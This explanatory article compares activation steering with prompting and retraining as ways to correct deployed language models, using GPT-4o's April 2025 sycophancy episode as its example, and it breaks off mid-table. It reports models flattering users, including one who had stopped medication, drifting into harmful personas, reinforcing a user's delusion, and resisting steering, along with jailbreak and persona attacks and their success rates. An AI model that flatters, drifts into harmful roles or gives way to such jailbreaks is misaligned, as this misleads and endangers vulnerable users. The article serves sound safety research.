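# Activation steering as a way to correct deployed language models, between prompting and retraining

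## What activation steering does and what a correction to a deployed model must achieve

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs. A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. To choose each piece, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Steering shifts some of these numbers in a chosen direction, such as towards formality or away from flattery. It doesn't change what the user typed or the model's weights, which are the permanent numbers the model acquired in training. Steering therefore sits between two more familiar ways of changing a model, writing better instructions for it and training it further. The practical question is whether a company that finds a fault in a model people already use can correct it by steering, more reliably than with a prompt and more cheaply than with retraining.

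### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, give in to or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, is a good test case. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By the company's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users soon noticed that the chatbot praised them more or less regardless of what they wrote. In *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken reported for the BBC that one person told the chatbot they had decided to stop taking medication, and it replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". Another was praised after describing how they had steered a runaway trolley away from a toaster and into several animals.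 These reports come from screenshots and recollections on social media, and OpenAI would not comment on the medication case, but it did not dispute the general pattern.

OpenAI responded in two stages. Late on Sunday 27 April it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places ahead of every conversation. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) posted the wording before and after, which somebody had extracted from the chatbot. The old text included the line "Try to match the user's vibe", and the new text included instructions to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison added in an update that OpenAI had confirmed that the old line did not cause the problem and that the new wording was only a workaround until the company could withdraw the model. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. This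 took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

The real cause was in the training. OpenAI makes an update by taking a model already trained on a large body of text and training it further, first on examples of ideal answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This kind of signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to reward answers that agree with them, and OpenAI came to believe that this signal, together with other changes in the update, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept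 sycophancy in check. Each change had looked like an improvement when the company examined it alone. OpenAI's earlier post that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to putting too much weight on short-term feedback. This fits the definition in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which says that a sycophantic system exploits the quirks of its human raters and so looks better without improving.

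OpenAI also explained why it had missed the problem. None of its required pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. This is the company's own early diagnosis, and nobody outside can rerun the training to check it. Still, it explains why the prompt edit could only be a patch, since the tendency to flatter was in the weights and the new instructions didn't change them.

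A provider in OpenAI's position has four ways to correct a released model. It can edit the system prompt, which changes the text the model reads. It can steer, which changes the activations. It can fine-tune, which changes the weights through further training; a form called LoRA needs less compute because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on to them. Or it can roll back to an older version. Rolling back is the surest way to remove a fault introduced by an update, but it also discards everything else in the update, which in April 2025 included better use of fresh data. It also requires an older version without the fault, which OpenAI would not have had if GPT-4o had flattered its users this badly from its first day.

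OpenAI edited the prompt, rolled back the update, and promised changes to its training methods and system prompts. Neither of its two posts mentions steering. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Fortune (2025) that targeted interventions might bring small improvements, but that fully fixing sycophancy would need more substantial changes to how companies develop and train their models. Many researchers who work on steering are more hopeful. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) presents steering as a third option besides changing a model's inputs and changing its weights. Which view is right depends largely on what steering does inside a model.

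### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect an earlier "river", and a second step then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next.

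Most work on steering relies on the picture of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes each token as having a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector, computes something, and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. The vector holds hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. In steering, an activation is the value of this vector for one token at one layer.

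Two features of this design make steering possible. First, the stream is a sum, so an engineer can add a term to it, and later layers will process that term just as they process a contribution from an earlier layer. Elhage and colleagues observe that information in the stream stays there unless a later layer actively removes it. Second, no single position in the list has a built-in meaning. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. So if a model represents something like flattery in its stream, there is no reason to expect it to do so in a single number. Researchers look instead for a direction, a particular combination of many numbers that rise and fall together.

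The existence of such directions is an empirical finding, and an old one for the field. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces it to Word2vec, an early system that represented words as vectors, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to "queen". Researchers later found similar directions inside language models for sentiment, honesty and refusal. Some traits may not have one, and a direction that tracks a trait in one setting may not track it in another.

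A model's weights are the same for every user and every sentence, but it computes new activations for each token and can discard them afterwards. Steering changes only the activations, so the stored model stays the same, and a provider could in principle steer one conversation and not the next.

### How to make a steering vector and apply it

A steering vector is a direction in activation space that one adds or subtracts to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. The clearest method for making one is contrastive activation addition (CAA). *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) tests it on seven behaviours, including sycophancy.

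The method starts with pairs of contrasting examples. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with two possible answers, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. For sycophancy, they made two copies of each question, one ending with the letter of the sycophantic answer and the other with that of the non-sycophantic answer. Since the copies differ in a single token, most of what the model computes about the topic, wording and format is identical in both and will cancel out. A single pair would still leave a lot of noise, so they used hundreds.

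Next they ran the model on every example, recorded the activation at the answer letter, and took the average difference between the two versions. In symbols, with a⁺ and a⁻ for the activations of the two members of a pair and N for the number of pairs:

v = (1/N) · Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

This is the same as averaging each set separately and subtracting one average from the other. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, showed that the average difference, m, is the fixed vector v that brings the negative examples closest to their positive partners, as measured by the average of ‖a⁺ − a⁻ − v‖². That quantity equals the scatter of the individual differences around m, which v cannot affect, plus ‖m − v‖², which is zero only when v = m. The average difference also beat the alternatives in their tests on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model. When they used it to steer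 towards corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the model chose the matching answer 90% of the time, against 82% with a vector taken from a trained classifier. But the proof only concerns an average, and Im and Li acknowledge that if the differences scatter widely, the same v will overshoot on some inputs and do little on others.

The quality of a steering vector can depend on where the activations are read. Ye and colleagues varied only this and kept the rest of the procedure fixed. Steering succeeded 48% of the time on average across three open models when they took the activation at the end of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, just before the model began to answer. It succeeded 20% of the time when they averaged activations over the text of an answer that already displayed the behaviour. They argue that a useful vector captures what the model is about to do, and that text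 already written is a poorer guide to that. They also note that an earlier study of a few personality traits reached a different conclusion, so the question is still open. Two teams can therefore both report having "steered against sycophancy" with vectors of very different quality.

The engineer then has to choose a layer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer, adding and subtracting its vector and measuring the change on 50 held-out questions. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion version. They suggest that the model has not yet extracted the text's abstract content in the first layers, and that beyond about layer 17 it may already have used that content, so changing it comes too late.

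Last comes the steering strength, written α, the number that multiplies the vector before one adds it. For every token that the model generates, the activation h at the chosen layer becomes

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it. Im and Li tried six values between 0.5 and 3 on one set of questions, kept the best, and measured its effect on another set. Doubling the length of v has the same effect as doubling α, so the value of α means little by itself. Panickssery and colleagues therefore rescaled their vectors to a common length. They also limited the range of α because they found that large values made the text worse.

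A toy case with three numbers in place of several thousand shows the arithmetic. Let the activation be h = (2, 1, 0) and the sycophancy vector v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. How much sycophancy the activation contains is its component along v: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2.0. With α = −1.5 the engineer adds (−0.9, −1.2, 0) and gets

h′ = (1.1, −0.2, 0)

The component along v is now 1.1 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is 1.5 lower than before. The part of h at right angles to v has not changed.

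The same example shows two weaknesses. First, the formula subtracts 1.5 however small the component is. A token with activation (0, 0.5, 1) has a component of only 0.4, and steering takes it to −1.1, perhaps well into a range that never occurs without steering. Activation capping, a later variant, intervenes only when the component leaves a set range. Second, steering also changes other traits whose directions overlap with v. If the model represents warmth along (1, 0, 0), which is not at right angles to v, the correction for sycophancy also cuts warmth from 2 to 1.1. Such overlap occurs in real models. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for ten personality traits and found that "nervous" and "careless" point in partly the same direction, probably because texts about anxious people often describe them as distracted or clumsy.

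### From two words to a written description

Researchers developed the method over about two years. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a basic version called activation addition. Earlier researchers had searched for steering vectors by numerical optimisation, which took extra computation for every new vector. Turner and colleagues ran the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's. Without steering, a model continued "I hate you because" with an insult. When they added the resulting vector to its activations, it continued with a declaration of love. They also tested a vector for weddings on GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered texts contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without steering.

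Making a model talk about weddings is quite different from making it honest with its users, and a vector from a single pair of prompts also captures any unrelated differences between them. Panickssery and colleagues judged that activation addition did not work consistently across behaviours and prompts, so they used the large sets of pairs described above and applied the resulting vectors to models trained in much the same way as commercial chatbots. In their opening example, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. Llama 2 called this a great idea when the sycophancy vector was added at a strength of 2. With the vector subtracted at the same strength, it declined to recommend the diet and explained why.

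CAA still needs somebody to find or write hundreds of suitable questions for each behaviour. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automated that work. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait or role, such as sycophancy or "skeptic". The method needs only the trait's name and a written description of it. Feng and colleagues, who reused the method, describe its steps. A strong language model turns the description into five pairs of opposing system prompts, forty questions likely to bring the trait out, and a scoring guide. The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two sets of answers.

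Other groups have adjusted the details. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which used a small Llama model, averaged only the answers whose trait scores fell on the correct side of 50 out of 100, to keep the positive set from filling up with answers that didn't follow the instructions. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extends the extraction to 53 traits, including sycophancy. The automation is the main appeal for a company with a misbehaving model, because an engineer could describe the problem in a sentence and have a candidate vector soon afterwards.

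It would only be a candidate, however. The same steering strength affects some traits far more than others. In one test by Feng and colleagues, a strength of 2 raised the score for nervousness from 13 to 97 out of 100 but raised self-interest only from 8 to 21, which they attribute to the model's safety training. Success on the method's own questions is also weak evidence that a vector will work in a live service. Feng and colleagues build the vector from half of the forty questions and test it on the other half, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) keeps the two sets apart in the same way. This guards against a vector that fits only the exact questions used to build it, but one language model wrote both halves from one description, and real users will write things that those questions do not cover. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* finds that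 the direction for a given trait shifts when a prompt puts the model into a different persona, so a vector from the default assistant may have less effect once a user has set up a role-play.

Steering requires access to a model's activations. OpenAI doesn't give its customers that access to GPT-4o, so outside researchers work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The studies that established activation addition and CAA used models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, which is small compared with the strongest systems now in service.

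### Five tests for a correction

OpenAI's two measures in April 2025 failed in different ways. The prompt edit took effect within hours and cost almost nothing, but OpenAI did not trust it to hold for more than a day or so. The rollback removed the new flattery, but also whatever was good in the update. The fault had got through because OpenAI had plenty of favourable measurements but none of sycophancy. Developers could miss a fault in a correction in the same way, for example if it produces a model that contradicts everybody, including the users who are right. Whichever method a provider chooses, a correction to a deployed model should pass five tests.

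1. It works on the target behaviour, so that the model flatters less and gives in less to users who are wrong, while still agreeing with those who are right.
2. It holds on new inputs, including topics, phrasings, roles and long conversations that played no part in building it.
3. It leaves the rest alone, which covers the model's knowledge, reasoning and fluency as well as its readiness to refuse harmful requests.
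4. It is cheap and quick enough that a provider can build it, check it and apply it across a whole service within days, without slowing the model noticeably.
5. It can be undone, so that if the correction turns out to do harm the provider can switch it off and have exactly the earlier model back.

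## The case for steering as a correction between prompts and retraining

Developers can't foresee every fault in a model before they release it, and users keep finding new ways to make models misbehave. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) consider what a provider should do when a fault turns up after release. Retraining the whole model would change its behaviour for everyone, including people who have built software on it and never encountered the fault. Stickland and colleagues propose keeping fine-tuning for large corrections and adding a lighter layer that picks out suspicious requests and steers only those. They and other proponents base their case on five claims, all of which are open to some doubt.

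### The proponents' argument and the doubts about it

Proponents claim that a flaw often corresponds to a direction in activation space and that a few examples are enough to find it, which would let an engineer begin a correction without a large training set. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), which compares steering with other ways of adapting a model, cites earlier work that found roughly 80 to 100 contrasting pairs per trait to be enough, with little gain from adding more.

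The word "often" is the weak point in this claim. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites findings that success varies dramatically between behaviours, and that for some concepts the vector does the opposite of what was intended. A good average can also hide failures on single inputs, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the share of test questions on which steering lowers the model's preference for the intended answer. Suppose a vector raises that preference by 3 points on 70 questions out of 100 and lowers it by 1 point on the other 30. The average change is a gain of 1.8 points, even though steering made the model worse on 30 questions. Ostermann and colleagues accept that some concepts may have no clean direction, but say that steering only needs approximate directions that are common enough. That may be true of the method in general,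 but it won't help a provider trying to correct a fault that has no such direction.

Steering also lets a provider adjust the strength of a correction continuously, whereas a sentence in a prompt is either there or not. In principle, a provider could reduce flattery a little, check the result, and then reduce it further. But behaviour doesn't always change smoothly with strength. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for five traits on a 35-billion-weight model that can use tools. The effects on autonomy and deference grew smoothly with strength until the output suddenly collapsed. The vector for eagerness to use tools made the model worse at medium strengths and switched it to a different, stable behaviour at high ones. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration only made the model ask its user fewer questions, and it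 didn't take any other action instead. Neither the length of a vector nor the depth of its layer predicted which pattern would appear.

Sycophancy seems to respond more predictably to changes in steering strength. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers with vectors for critical roles, plots smooth curves over much of the range, though some settings broke down at high strength on a Qwen model. An engineer still has to measure the whole curve for each new vector, because half the strength may not give half the effect.

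Proponents also point out that a provider can remove steering at once, and can apply it to one request and not another. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and Stickland and colleagues note that software can add a different vector to each request in a batch. But a provider can delete a line from a prompt just as easily, or detach a LoRA add-on, or send suspicious requests to a different model. Stickland and colleagues list these alternatives, and say that steering needs very little computation but that the smallest kind of LoRA comes close.

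Choosing which requests to steer is a separate problem. Stickland and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model. It flagged 67% of the requests in their adversarial test, some of which were not clearly harmful, but also one in five ordinary requests. A separate safety model flagged 70% of the adversarial requests and none of the ordinary ones, but it was as large as the model it guarded, so it roughly doubled the memory needed.

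The clearest argument for steering over prompting is that users cannot contradict a steering vector as they can a written instruction. They cannot quote the vector back to the model or tell the model to ignore it, and in one comparison steering withstood attacks that defeated a system prompt. Users' messages can still weaken the vector's effect without mentioning it, because they shape the activations to which the software adds the vector.

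A model can also counteract steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and found that 3.8% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B broke off with a remark like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still active. Smaller models did so less often. They warn that the same tendency could interfere with beneficial steering. The rate is low, and a shift off topic is probably easier for a model to detect than a shift towards candour. But the strongest deployed models are more capable than Llama 3.3 70B, and the rate may not be low in them.

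The last argument for steering is that it can be ready sooner than retraining. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) report in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* that most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat, with most of that time spent on an automatic search for good settings. Retraining a large chatbot takes longer. A new prompt is faster still, though, and OpenAI needed only about a day to roll GPT-4o back to an earlier version in April 2025. A provider must also check a steered model as carefully as any other update, which may take much longer than building the vector. Steering's speed therefore matters most when a new prompt has failed and there is no sound older version to restore.

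### Eight criteria for comparing the methods

Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering is a form of model adaptation in its own right, and they rate it and the established forms on the same eight criteria. The table shows their ratings for three established methods and for steering with average differences, the family that includes CAA. A plus means that published studies commonly demonstrate the quality, a minus means that they report a limitation or drawback, and a zero means that the evidence is mixed, thin or dependent on the task.

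| Criterion | What it asks | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Is behaviour stable across repeated runs and similar inputs? | 0 | + | + | + |
| Generalisation | Does the change carry over to unfamiliar settings? | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| Specificity | Does it leave unrelated behaviour alone? | 0 | − | 0 | + |
| Compute efficiency | Does it need little computation? | + | − | + | + |
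| Data efficiency | Does it work with few examples? | + | − | 0 | + |
| Composability | Can several changes work together? | + | − | + | 0 |
| Usability | Is it easy to apply and evaluate? | + | − | − | 0 |
| Reversibility | Can one undo it? | + | − | + | + |

Steering is the only one of the four with a plus for both reliability and specificity, which is the middle position its proponents claim for it. Some of the ratings are generous to steering, however. The plus for reliability comes from tests on inputs much like those used to build the vector. The rating drops to zero for unfamiliar inputs, which matter more after release. Ostermann and colleagues support the plus for specificity by citing CAA, which lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 2 to 4%. The minus for the reversibility of full fine-tuning assumes that nobody has kept the old weights, but OpenAI had kept them.

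A larger gap is that no criterion measures how much of the fault a method removes, so the table can't show whether steering reduces sycophancy more than a good prompt does. Ostermann and colleagues call the ratings "indicative rather than definitive" and say that methods with similar ratings may differ substantially in accuracy.

They also recommend changing the weights when a correction should be global, lasting and general. They recommend prompts for quick, exploratory changes for a particular task, and steering for changes that are temporary or depend on context. A chatbot that flatters everybody about everything has a global fault, so on this advice its provider should eventually change the weights. The provider could use steering in the meantime, or for a model that gives in to users only in certain kinds of conversation.

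### From constant addition to steering on demand

Stickland and colleagues measured how adding the same vector to every token affects the quality of Llama 2's answers, using MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on which GPT-4 grades answers out of ten. They steered the model towards harmlessness and tested it with an attack that supplies the first words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. Steering strongly enough to reduce the attack's success rate from 92% to 74% also lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.53 to 4.67. They estimate that losing one point can be as bad as halving the computation used in the model's original training. This loss of quality would affect every user, including the majority who had sent nothing harmful.

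*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) explains why the loss occurs. Many tokens already fit the behaviour the engineer wants. Steering them barely changes the behaviour, but it still moves the activations away from the range in which the model learned to work, and these shifts add up over the course of an answer.

One remedy is to prepare the model for steering. Stickland and colleagues trained Llama 2 so that its answers to ordinary requests stayed close to the originals even with a vector added. Afterwards it scored 5.17 on MT-Bench at the strength that again held the attack to 74%. This recovers part of the loss but requires a training run, which steering was meant to avoid. One run can serve many later vectors, though, so a provider could do it in advance. Steering also reduced handwritten jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what it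 was trained to refuse, less than a system prompt or LoRA training did. These jailbreaks succeeded against the unmodified model 20.3% of the time. Constant steering at the same high strength lowered this to 17.6%. A system prompt that urged caution lowered it to 11.6%, but the model then refused so many harmless requests that it scored only 3.54 on MT-Bench. LoRA training lowered the rate to 14.3% and kept the score at 6.43. Stickland and colleagues conclude that steering is useful on top of fine-tuning but does not replace it.

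The other remedy is to steer only when something calls for it. Lee and colleagues built this into the steering formula with a method called conditional activation steering. It uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector, in their case for refusal. The condition vector c represents a kind of request, such as a harmful one. While the model reads the prompt, the software compares the activation h with c and steers only if the comparison passes a threshold:

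h′ = h + f(s) · αv

Here s is the cosine similarity between h and the part of h that lies along c. It is close to 1 when h points mostly along c and close to 0 when h is nearly at right angles to c. The function f equals 1 when s is on the chosen side of a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. Once f equals 1, the software adds αv throughout the rest of the answer.

Lee and colleagues built a condition vector for harmful requests by generating 4,050 such requests in 45 categories, pairing each with a harmless one, and extracting the main direction separating the two groups. They then tested seven open models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion weights, refused 19.3% of the harmful prompts without steering and 83.3% with conditional steering, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Steering without the condition had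 raised refusals of both. Engineers can also combine conditions, for example so that a model refuses requests that involve hate speech or ask for legal advice. They can also reverse a condition, so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions.

Each condition in these tests was a type of content, and the conditions worked best when the content was distinctive. Hate speech, for example, made a clearer condition than legal opinions. Sycophancy is harder to distinguish because a user can invite flattery on any subject. A condition vector for it would have to detect a situation, such as a user who is wrong and wants agreement, and Lee and colleagues did not test any conditions of that kind.

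Later methods make the decision at a finer scale. Eshraghi and colleagues fix the share of tokens that may be steered and test two rules for choosing them. One rule picks the tokens whose activations lie furthest from the desired behaviour. The other also keeps a running average of recent shortfalls, so it steers more when the shortfall persists than when a single token strays. On two base models (models without assistant training), these rules shifted behaviour more than other ways of allocating the same amount of steering, and they preserved fluency best. *GAPS* (2026) decides separately for each number within an activation. It changes a number only if that number separates wanted from unwanted examples and its current value is more typical of the unwanted ones.

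### The Assistant Axis

Activation capping needs no separate condition, because the software only checks the component along the steering direction itself. The method does need a direction with a recognisable normal range. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found one that indicates how closely a model's behaviour matches its usual assistant persona.

Their starting point is that a language model can play many characters, and that companies train it to play one in particular, the helpful assistant. They had a language model help draw up 275 roles, from editor and jester to oracle and ghost, with five system prompts for each. They put the same 240 questions to the model under each prompt, which gives 1,200 answers per role. Another model picked out the answers that fully adopted the role, and the average activation over those answers became the role's vector. They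 also collected 1,200 answers in the model's ordinary voice. The Assistant Axis at each layer is

v = (average activation of the ordinary assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

Lu and colleagues did this for three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a check, they computed the main direction along which the role vectors vary, leaving out the assistant. In all three models, this direction was similar to the axis and ordered the roles in nearly the same way, with evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. Steering along the axis also had the expected effects. When prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen. After they steered it away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience.

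They then tracked three models' positions on the axis through conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. The models mostly stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing. All three moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations about emotional problems and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI, although nobody was trying to jailbreak them. Typical triggers were users disclosing distress or demanding that the model stop hedging and describe its inner experience.

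Lu and colleagues call this persona drift, though the change may not be gradual. The user's latest message predicted a model's position on the axis quite well, accounting for 53 to 77% of the variation, but it predicted little of the change since the previous answer. Practical questions could also bring a model back. In one conversation, Qwen was playing a broker of inside information and began to refuse some of the unethical requests after the user had asked for several ordinary explanations.

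The risk of harm tends to be higher when a model is further from the assistant end of the axis. Lu and colleagues opened 2,750 conversations with different roles and questions, and followed each opening with 440 harmful requests. The further the model's first answer was from the assistant end, the more often it complied with those requests, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, because the demon was more harmful than the angel even though both are about equally far from the assistant end. The axis therefore measures departures from the model's usual character, some of which are harmless.

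### Activation capping

For an axis v of length 1 and a floor τ, capping changes an activation h by the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of h along v, computed as in the toy example with three numbers. Suppose the floor is 1.2. If the component is 0.5, then 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7. This is less than 0, so the rule subtracts −0.7 times v, which is the same as adding 0.7 times v, and the component rises to 1.2. If the component is 2.0, then 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. The smaller of 0.8 and 0 is 0, so h stays the same. Constant addition at a strength of 0.7 would have raised this second component to 2.7, even though it was already above the floor.

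Despite its name, the rule as written sets a minimum. Lu and colleagues note that replacing min with max turns it into a maximum, which would suit a sycophancy vector. In the earlier toy example, a maximum of 1.2 would lower the component of 2.0 and leave the component of 0.4 unchanged, whereas constant subtraction changed both.

To choose the floor, Lu and colleagues measured the component along the axis for 912,000 recorded answers, some in the assistant's voice and some in other roles. They tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles over different ranges of layers, since capping a single layer had little effect. The best trade-off between safety and ability came from a floor at the 25th percentile, with capping at layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

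Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% in tests on 1,100 jailbreaks, in which a user tells the model to adopt a harmful persona, such as an extremist or a stalker, and then asks that persona a question. (Anthropic's summary of the study gives roughly 50%.) Scores held steady on four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for general knowledge, GSM8k for school mathematics and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. Some settings raised a score slightly. This is a much better trade-off than Stickland and colleagues got from constant steering, although the models and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison. Capping is still far from complete protection. Without it, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working.

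Lu and colleagues describe Qwen's replies in one conversation as sycophantic reinforcement of the user's beliefs. A simulated user comes to believe that they are awakening Qwen's consciousness. Qwen hedges at first, but as the user pushes back, the component along the axis falls. When the user mentions that their family is worried, Qwen replies, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping on, Qwen discussed AI consciousness in measured terms, did not reinforce the delusion, and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In two other conversations with isolated and distressed users, uncapped models cast themselves as the user's only companion or endorsed a wish to leave the world behind. In the replays, capped models encouraged the users to seek contact with other people.

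The replays suggest that some sycophancy occurs when a model slips out of its assistant character, and that capping can reduce that kind. But they cover only a few chosen conversations, and a real user would have answered the capped model differently. Lu and colleagues did not measure how often sycophancy occurred. Capping along this axis also might not have helped with GPT-4o in April 2025, because training had made flattery part of the model's ordinary assistant character, and capping holds a model to that character.

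The headline figure may also look better than it would on fresh tests, because Lu and colleagues appear to have chosen the layers and the floor by their results on the same jailbreaks and benchmarks they report. The four benchmarks leave out a good deal, including long documents and creative writing. Creative writing matters here because requests for a particular literary voice were among the messages that moved models along the axis.

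Capping may also act more often than Anthropic suggests when it describes the method as a light touch that leaves most behaviour alone. Lu and colleagues report that the chosen floor sits at about the average value for ordinary assistant answers, so a good share of normal answers probably fall below it. The problem is clearer outside English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis separately in 31 languages from Qwen 3 32B. The English axis had a similarity of 0.911 with the Spanish one, on a scale where 1 means identical, but only 0.378 with the Swahili one. When the floor was set on English data, the model's default state lay above it in English and below it in all 30 other languages. Capping would therefore alter the model's normal behaviour in those 30 languages, most of all in the ones with little text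 on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not run capped conversations in these languages, so nobody knows how much users would notice, but they suggest that providers may have to set the floor separately for each language.

The models in these capping studies are all open-weight and answer without a separate reasoning stage (Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning). None is a frontier model, and Lu and colleagues consider putting capping into a live product an unsolved problem.

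## The case that a well-written prompt works as well or better

A company that wants to change a deployed chatbot can edit its system prompt, and there is a serious argument that this is enough. Training on example answers has already given the model a lot of practice at following written instructions. The model can draw on that practice to apply a line such as "be direct and don't flatter the user" wherever it is relevant to the sentence being written. A steering vector bypasses this learned ability and, in its basic form, shifts the model's activations by the same amount throughout the response.

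Some people who work on steering accept much of this. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defend one family of steering methods but call it "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a product. They expect prompting to remain hard to match because companies train models to respond to prompts, and they say the comparison can seem unfair for the same reason. A provider with a faulty product only needs to know which correction works, even if the comparison may well be unfair as a contest between research ideas.

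### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), whose results shaped this debate, is a benchmark that tests steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same task. Earlier studies had mostly tested a few steering methods on a small scale, often without comparing them to prompting. In *AxBench*, the model has to answer an ordinary request while working in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers used the 2- and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google, and drew 500 concepts for each test from a public catalogue of the models' features. The methods that needed training could learn each concept from up to 144 example texts, half of which contained it. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers placed it before the user's request.

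Another language model then graded each reply from 0 to 2 on three points: how well it includes the concept (c), how relevant it is to the request (r) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. A reply with 2 for relevance, 2 for fluency and 1 for the concept gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. The same reply with 0 for the concept gets 0, although an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

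This rule heavily penalizes a method that steers too little on some inputs and too much on others. Suppose a steered model writes ten replies. Five score 2 for relevance and fluency but 0 for the concept, because they leave it out. Three score 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for relevance, because they ignore the request. These eight replies all score 0 overall. The last two score 2 for the concept and 1 each for relevance and fluency, so each gets 3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2 overall. The average overall score is only 0.24, although the separate averages are 1.0 for the concept, 1.2 for relevance and 1.5 for fluency, none of which would look disastrous on its own.

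The simplest steering method in AxBench, difference-in-means, scored almost exactly that. It belongs to the same family as CAA. The benchmark also included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to break activations into many separate features, each with a direction that an engineer can use as a steering vector. The table shows the main averages over both models and two layers in each.

| Method | How it works | Average score (0 to 2) |
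|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts a written instruction before the request | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Makes trained edits to the activations of the prompt's tokens | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains a small add-on to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one vector both to detect the concept and to bring it out | 0.543 |
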